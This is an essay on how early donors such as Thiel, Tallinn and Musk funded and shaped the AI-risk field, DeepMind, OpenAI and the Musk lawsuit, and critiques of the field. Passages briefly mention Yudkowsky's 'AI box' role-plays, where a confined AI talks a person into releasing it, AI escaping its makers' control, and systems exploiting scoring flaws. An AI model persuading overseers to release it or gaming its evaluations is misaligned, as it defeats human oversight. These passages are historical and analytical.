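DeepMind's founders made safety a condition of the sale. The terms banned weapons applications and required an independent committee to oversee artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026). Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) reported the sale and the ethics board together on January 26.

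A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that Google and DeepMind signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, in the year before the purchase. Senior London barristers had written the contract, which gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology that DeepMind might create. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. If so, the board was not independent of DeepMind, though it could protect the company from Google.

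Outsiders could not check how the board worked. Hassabis said in a 2016 MIT Technology Review interview that he would probably name its members "shortly" (quoted in pbokelly, 2016, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence*). He also said DeepMind was "nowhere near anything we would be worried about" and that the point for now was to get everyone up to speed. The names were still secret when Hodson wrote, five years after the sale.

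As Hodson's source described it, the agreement also had an important gap, because somebody had to decide that a system counted as AGI before the board could take control. DeepMind has since built Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and Hassabis has told Mallaby that he no longer sees this work as a distraction from AGI research.

It is also unclear whether the investors deserve any credit for these terms. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the sale, and he and Legg had their own interest in AI safety, having met at a lecture on it. As a director, Tallinn was well placed to press for safeguards, but he may not have done so.

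### From research grants to a laboratory

OpenAI was founded partly because Google owned DeepMind. On May 25, 2015, eight days after the deadline for full proposals in FLI's grant competition, Sam Altman emailed Musk. Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. Musk answered that the idea was probably worth a conversation. Their emails later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit.

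OpenAI announced its founding on December 11, 2015. It named Musk, Thiel, Altman and several other people and companies as donors and said they had together committed $1 billion. It gave no figure for any individual, and it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the total in the next few years.

Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, originally planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk told them this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He suggested announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide.

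Musk paid $38 million during OpenAI's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the money went through an intermediary. The $38 million was almost four times his gift to FLI but less than 4 percent of the announced $1 billion. OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised more than $90 million from its other donors. It is unclear how much of that came from Thiel.

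When OpenAI launched, Musk said that a nonprofit would have no obligation to maximize profits. He also argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was giving as many people as possible access to it, so that no individual or small group could dominate everyone else. Research grants could not spread access in this way. OpenAI was an attempt to change who built advanced AI, whereas FLI's grants paid for safety work that might help whoever built it.

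This reasoning addressed the danger that a few people would misuse AI. It did much less to address the one that MIRI and FHI mostly studied, that nobody would be able to control the system. If a sufficiently capable AI could escape its makers' control, spreading the ability to build one would create more chances for that to happen.

### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI the $38 million as a charitable donation, so he received no shares. In early 2018 he proposed to control OpenAI, either by taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by making OpenAI part of Tesla. Altman, Brockman and another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, refused, and Musk left the board that year. In 2023 he founded a competing company, xAI.

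Musk then sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner. He accused them of "stealing a charity" by setting up a for-profit affiliate. His own 2018 proposal weakens the complaint, because one version of it would also have given OpenAI a for-profit arm, under his control.

On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, because any harm he suffered had occurred before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

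The time limits came first on the verdict form, and the jury never reached the accusations. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He was right that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed the purpose of its first donors' gifts.

The case was still going in August 2026, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language account, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). Musk had asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ended. She had not granted it, and he had not yet filed a notice of appeal. xAI has filed an appeal, but in a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.

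The remaining claims are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI argue, for example, that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding them. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI has counterclaims, including one for unfair competition. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reports that she appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to seek a settlement. The pending claims are unlikely to determine what the founding donors were promised.

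### Did the donors speed up AI?

Critics say the same small circle warned people about advanced AI and helped bring it about. DeepMind found its first major investor, who supplied 70 percent of its initial money, through the Singularity Institute's conference. Musk's boast may have encouraged Google to buy the company. Worry about Google's lead then helped lead to OpenAI's founding. In 2022 Google had working chatbots but held them back because it feared that their false answers would damage its reputation. TBPN Digest reports that OpenAI released its chatbot first, which forced Google to release its own.

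Musk and Tallinn invested in a technology they considered a threat, which leaves them more open to a charge of hypocrisy than Thiel, who had said publicly that he wanted faster progress.

The donors' defenders can argue that the companies would have found the money anyway, and for DeepMind's later years this is convincing. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash when Google bought it, and Hassabis had a plan to pay for research by designing games. Facebook also wanted to buy the company. Some other investor would almost certainly have taken Tallinn's 1 percent.

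The defence is weaker for 2010, when few investors took AI seriously. Hassabis would hardly have spent a year trying to reach Thiel if he had known many other likely investors. Losing Thiel might only have delayed DeepMind, but a delay could have mattered. The company hired many of the best young researchers early, often from parts of Europe where Google and Facebook were not yet looking. Its Go program beat a world champion a decade earlier than experts had predicted, although this may be partly because the experts predicted badly.

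The LessWrong reviewer cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But Musk helped fund OpenAI and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, so neither company is evidence of what would have happened if donors worried about AI had kept their money.

Tallinn's own defence of his investments depends on his money displacing that of other investors. This can happen when a company is raising a fixed sum and has more willing investors than it needs. If an investor worried about AI risk takes a share, an indifferent one gets less, and the company grows no faster than it otherwise would. It also gains a shareholder who may argue for safety.

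That was probably Tallinn's situation at DeepMind, but his influence was limited. He held about 1 percent of the company, and after Google bought it he had no shares to vote. Displacement is also hard to combine with influence, because an investor whom the company can easily replace has little power to demand safeguards, and one with real power has probably also helped the company grow.

Tallinn has since told Semafor that his strategy, which he called "Plan A," failed. He complained of a gap between worrying in private and avoiding, in public, any step that would address the problem. By then he had invested more than $100 million in over 100 start-ups, so he was judging his whole approach, not just DeepMind.

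Documents could settle some of the disagreement. DeepMind's early correspondence would show whether other investors had offered Hassabis similar money in 2010. Several serious offers would mean that Thiel's investment made little difference to the pace of AI, while repeated refusals would support the accusation. Drafts of the agreement with Google would show who asked for the safety terms, and the Ethics Board's minutes would show whether the board ever changed a decision. For OpenAI, the most useful evidence would be Google's internal plans from 2022. If Google intended to release a chatbot within months anyway, OpenAI's effect on the timing was small.

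## How far the donors steered the field

The field of AI risk was so small before 2015 that one person's gift could determine whether a group kept going. Donors could therefore shape the field a great deal, even if they never told anyone what to study.

### Spending on AI risk up to 2017

The most detailed estimate for these years is in Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organizations that explicitly tried to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Where an organization worked on several subjects, he estimated the share that went to AI. He tried to count money in the year people did the work, not the year a donor announced the grant.

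| Year | Estimated spending | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Almost all of it at FHI and MIRI |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Growth at MIRI, and the first researchers in industry |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | FLI's grants, and more hiring by companies |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | New academic centres |

Farquhar gave no figures for earlier years. Around 2010 the Singularity Institute spent about $500,000 a year. FHI's known income averaged roughly $400,000, and only part of that went to AI, so the total was probably under $1 million.

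Some of the later figures are rough too. Farquhar assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, and he called his 2017 forecast a very loose guess. He also warned that a researcher who moved from a poorly paid nonprofit job to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much, so spending probably grew faster than the amount of research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, updated in January 2025, still listed his tally as past work to build on.

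Farquhar assumed that the winners of FLI's 2015 competition spent 37 percent of their grants in 2016. That would be about $2.5 million, or roughly three-quarters of the field's growth that year. The competition, which Elon Musk funded, was therefore probably the largest cause of that growth.

Ordinary AI research attracted much larger gifts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018) counted nine donors who had publicly announced gifts for AI since 2015. Most wanted to develop or apply the technology. Musk's $10 million for FLI was less than 2 percent of the total. The list has no entry for OpenAI, so it leaves out some large gifts, including Musk's.

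Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, gave $125 million in February 2018 to the AI institute he had launched in Seattle. This was more than five times Farquhar's total for AI risk spending from 2014 to 2017. In 2017 Dwight Diercks, an executive at the chip company Nvidia, gave $34 million to the Milwaukee School of Engineering for a centre that would house courses in AI and related subjects. This gift was also larger than the AI risk field's total spending over those four years, though the school would probably spend it over a much longer period.

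Commercial investment was larger still. AI Impacts provisionally estimated that equity deals with AI start-ups totaled about $5 billion in 2016, more than 700 times Farquhar's figure for spending on AI risk.

### Did the donors set the agenda?

In 2014 the field consisted almost entirely of two groups, FHI and MIRI, and Farquhar thought its research was not very diverse. FHI mostly studied broad strategy, while MIRI had a focused technical programme and paid little attention to deep learning. The donors who kept these groups open therefore helped decide what the field studied.

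Direct steering is harder to show. Good evidence would be a condition attached to a gift, a recorded request, or a recipient's admission that it changed its plans for a donor, but few such cases are known.

| Funder | Documented act | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Brian and Sabine Atkins | Founded the Singularity Institute with Eliezer Yudkowsky | Shared responsibility for its first mission, building a Friendly AI |
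| James Martin's school at Oxford | Funded a programme on the effects of future technology | Left Nick Bostrom free to choose almost any subject |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founded the Cambridge centre and FLI | Helped decide that both would exist and what they were for |
| Elon Musk | Limited FLI to $2 million a year and one-year payments | Made long projects harder to plan but left the choice of projects to FLI |
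| Open Philanthropy | Had its adviser argue for 11 doubtful proposals in FLI's competition | Four of them won grants |

The intervention by Open Philanthropy, a professional grantmaker, is the clearest example of a funder changing which research took place. The Atkinses and Tallinn influenced the field as founders, when an organization chose its purpose.

The Singularity Institute changed direction twice while it depended on private donors. Around 2005 it turned from building advanced AI towards studying its dangers. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff attribute this first change to the institute's staff, who came to see that a superintelligent system might cause human extinction.

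Yudkowsky appears to have turned to AI safety before Peter Thiel became a major donor. Timelines Wiki dates his realization that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long proposal for designing such a system safely. Around May 2004 he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which suggested that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Thiel's first known large gift came in December 2005. Thiel also wanted faster progress in AI, so the institute was growing more cautious than its largest donor would have liked. The Atkinses were funding the institute while Yudkowsky changed his mind, but no known record shows what they thought of the change.

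Thiel may, however, have influenced the institute's mission. In 2007, the year the institute rewrote it to emphasize safe and stable systems, he backed a fundraiser for research on such systems. The timing alone doesn't show whether he asked for the new wording or the institute wrote both the mission and the fundraiser's text itself.

In 2012 and 2013 MIRI gave up public events and concentrated on mathematics. Thiel had supported the Singularity Summit from the start and had more reason than anyone to object when MIRI sold it, but he provided matching funds for MIRI's fundraiser the following winter. Jed McCaleb's large cryptocurrency gift also came after the sale, so both donors were helping MIRI carry out a plan it had already chosen.

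Tallinn's case is a better test of donor influence because he told Holden Karnofsky in 2011 that he wanted MIRI to develop safety tools such as tripwires. MIRI's 2015 workshops instead covered decision theory, reasoning under mathematical uncertainty, and how a system could trust a more capable successor. MIRI's work on systems that don't resist correction was closer to Tallinn's idea, but nothing suggests that he requested it.

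These cases are reasonable evidence that donors did not dictate the research, but they can't rule out quieter influence. Donors and staff met at parties and conferences, and an organization that depends on one person may avoid displeasing him without being asked. A donor who chooses a group because he already agrees with it also has little need to give it instructions.

By 2016, other people were also shaping the technical agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces much of the field's technical work to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose lead authors worked at Google. The 2016 paper set out five problems: preventing harmful side effects, stopping a system from exploiting flaws in how its designers score it, supervising a system when people can't check everything it does, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable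 in unfamiliar conditions. Dario Amodei, one of the lead authors, had advised Open Philanthropy on the FLI competition. That connection shows how small the field was, but it isn't evidence that a funder ordered the paper.

### Work that grant committees would probably have refused

A common defence of private giving is that it pays for work no grant committee would fund. The claim is plausible, but nobody really tested it with the Singularity Institute, because it began applying to grantmakers only in late 2013, after it had become MIRI. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the AI safety community as "very fringe". FHI's academic grants also support the claim, because they tied its staff to less relevant work.

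Yudkowsky's early writing is the best example. He worked outside any university, and his proposals for Friendly AI had no experimental support. He also ran at least three "AI box" sessions between 2002 and 2005, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk a volunteer into releasing it. Timelines Wiki records that he succeeded each time. Role-play with three volunteers is very weak evidence about real systems, and a science agency would have been very unlikely to fund it.

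Campos and Schiff credit MIRI and FHI with most of the early influential articles on AI risk, and note that researchers and policymakers still use terms the two groups promoted, such as "alignment" and "corrigibility". Transformer reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers consider Yudkowsky's work, including his Harry Potter story, important to their decision to join the field. At Oxford, funding with few restrictions gave Bostrom time to write *Superintelligence*.

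The institute cancelled its programming language, Flare, and never built the AI it had promised. MIRI's mathematics has a mixed record. "Logical Induction", published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and his collaborators, describes a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Timelines Wiki calls it a major breakthrough, but Open Philanthropy's reviewers had found most of the earlier MIRI work they examined unimpressive. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep much of its research private by default, which made the results harder for outsiders to judge. In 2024 it started an AI policy team.

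The donors therefore got much more from essays that described a problem than from attempts to solve it. A committee judging the institute in 2002 on its plan to build a superhuman AI would have been right to refuse funding, but it would also have turned away the person who wrote the essays.

Influential ideas aren't necessarily accurate. Campos and Schiff note the criticism that only a minority of people at MIRI and FHI had a background in technical AI research, so some of their concepts may fit real systems badly. A grant committee would probably have raised that objection early.

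### The charge that rich donors narrowed the field

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, make the most far-reaching criticism of the ideas behind this giving. Gebru is a computer scientist and Torres a philosopher. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping sets of ideas:

- transhumanism
- extropianism, an early and very optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects superintelligent machines and wants to guide their arrival
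- cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space
- rationalism, meaning the movement around LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority

Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI grew out of these ideas, which they trace to the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, the eugenicists' racism, class prejudice and other attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the systems' makers avoid responsibility.

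Gebru and Torres also have a practical objection to AGI. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system that will supposedly do anything. The two therefore want researchers to build systems with defined tasks and suitable safety procedures.

In this argument, the donors are the people who paid to spread these ideas. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists Thiel, Tallinn and Musk among current and former billionaires who have together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the movement. Spending on early AI risk work was only about $22 million from 2014 to 2017, even including Farquhar's forecast, so that sum must cover a much wider range of causes or companies, most of them later. The best-supported part of the charge against the early donors is that some of them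 also invested in companies trying to build AGI.

The connection to transhumanism is well documented. In January 2000 Yudkowsky sent a plan for reaching the Singularity to the singularitarian, extropian and transhumanist mailing lists. His institute sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. But a shared origin doesn't show that the donors held eugenic views, or that such views determined which research they funded. Effective altruism got its name only in 2011, so it can't explain why the Atkinses or Thiel started giving.

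Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, study the field's practices rather than its origins. They describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They analyze four activities that reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, join the forums, choose a career on their advice, then produce research for the same readers.

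Most of the money they discuss came after 2015, especially through the 2022 grants from cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation. But MIRI had an early version of the same cycle, in which Yudkowsky's blogs brought in many of its larger donors and at least one donor later joined its research staff. Donors helped create and sustain this pattern, which made the field less likely to hear from people who rejected its assumptions.

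Critics also object to the donors' focus on extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) sets out the charge that wealthy people worry about extinction because they are unlikely to suffer from AI in any other way. Harms such as biased software fall mostly on minorities. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of FLI in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

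*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes this answer and tries to measure the gap. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 percent of the safety papers, compared with 78 percent of the papers on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central. Silva and Oduro conclude that the field's definition of safety decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias.

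Their method explains part of this result. The models had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination but the definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial harm would normally count as ethics. Silva and Oduro recognize that the definitions were their main design decision, and would answer that these reflect how the field divides the subjects.

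In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer some support for that answer. They consider the simple view that any project meant to reduce harm from AI is safety research. Work on discrimination would then qualify. They find the view appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

None of these studies tests whether donors caused the division. Bostrom had defined existential risk by 2002, before FHI existed or Martin had paid for anything. The donors funded people who already considered extinction the most important harm, which allowed more people to work on it. This probably narrowed what the field studied, but it doesn't show that a donor told anyone to ignore discrimination.

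### Replies to the critics

Several people have criticized the TESCREAL label. Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats anyone who believes one of the seven ideas as believing them all, although an effective altruist may well worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had apparently become great friends with cosmists without ever meeting one. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the account highly polemical and said it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that what counts as polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

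Lazar's view carries extra weight because he has also criticized AI safety. In 2023 he and Alondra Nelson called the field a "near-monoculture", which Campos and Schiff partly connect to LessWrong's influence. Someone can think that too few kinds of people work on AI safety and still reject the claim that eugenics explains why.

The 2015 FLI grants are the best evidence against the charge that donors narrowed the field. One very rich man, Elon Musk, paid for most of them, yet they brought in economists, lawyers, roboticists and at least one prominent sceptic of runaway AI. Farquhar described academic technical research on AI safety in early 2017 as "very diverse", though most of its funding came through FLI. Musk's money therefore widened the range of disciplines and methods. The grants are weaker evidence against the criticism about whose harms researchers studied, because a project can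 be new to the field and still ignore discrimination.

It is also unclear whether the early donors took money away from research on present harms. Their gifts were too small to change AI research as a whole very much, and other donors soon supported research on present harms. In 2017 Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $10 million to start a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, as much as Musk had given FLI. Campos and Schiff also report that the AI ethics movement was unusually successful at getting governments' attention.

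Researchers often say that funding from sympathetic donors gives them more freedom than they would have in other jobs. Transformer reports that nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research offer much of the autonomy of a university without a company's commercial pressure. By contrast, a former OpenAI employee recalled that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, which affected what people were willing to study. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known funder, but the article criticizes the field's dependence on a few donors.

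In the article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, complained that funders influence research topics. He attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. He was describing recent years, and his claim about their motives is an inference. Grant recipients are also poor witnesses to how much a funder narrowed a field, because they proposed something the funder liked. Rejected applicants, and people who never applied because they expected rejection, would know more.
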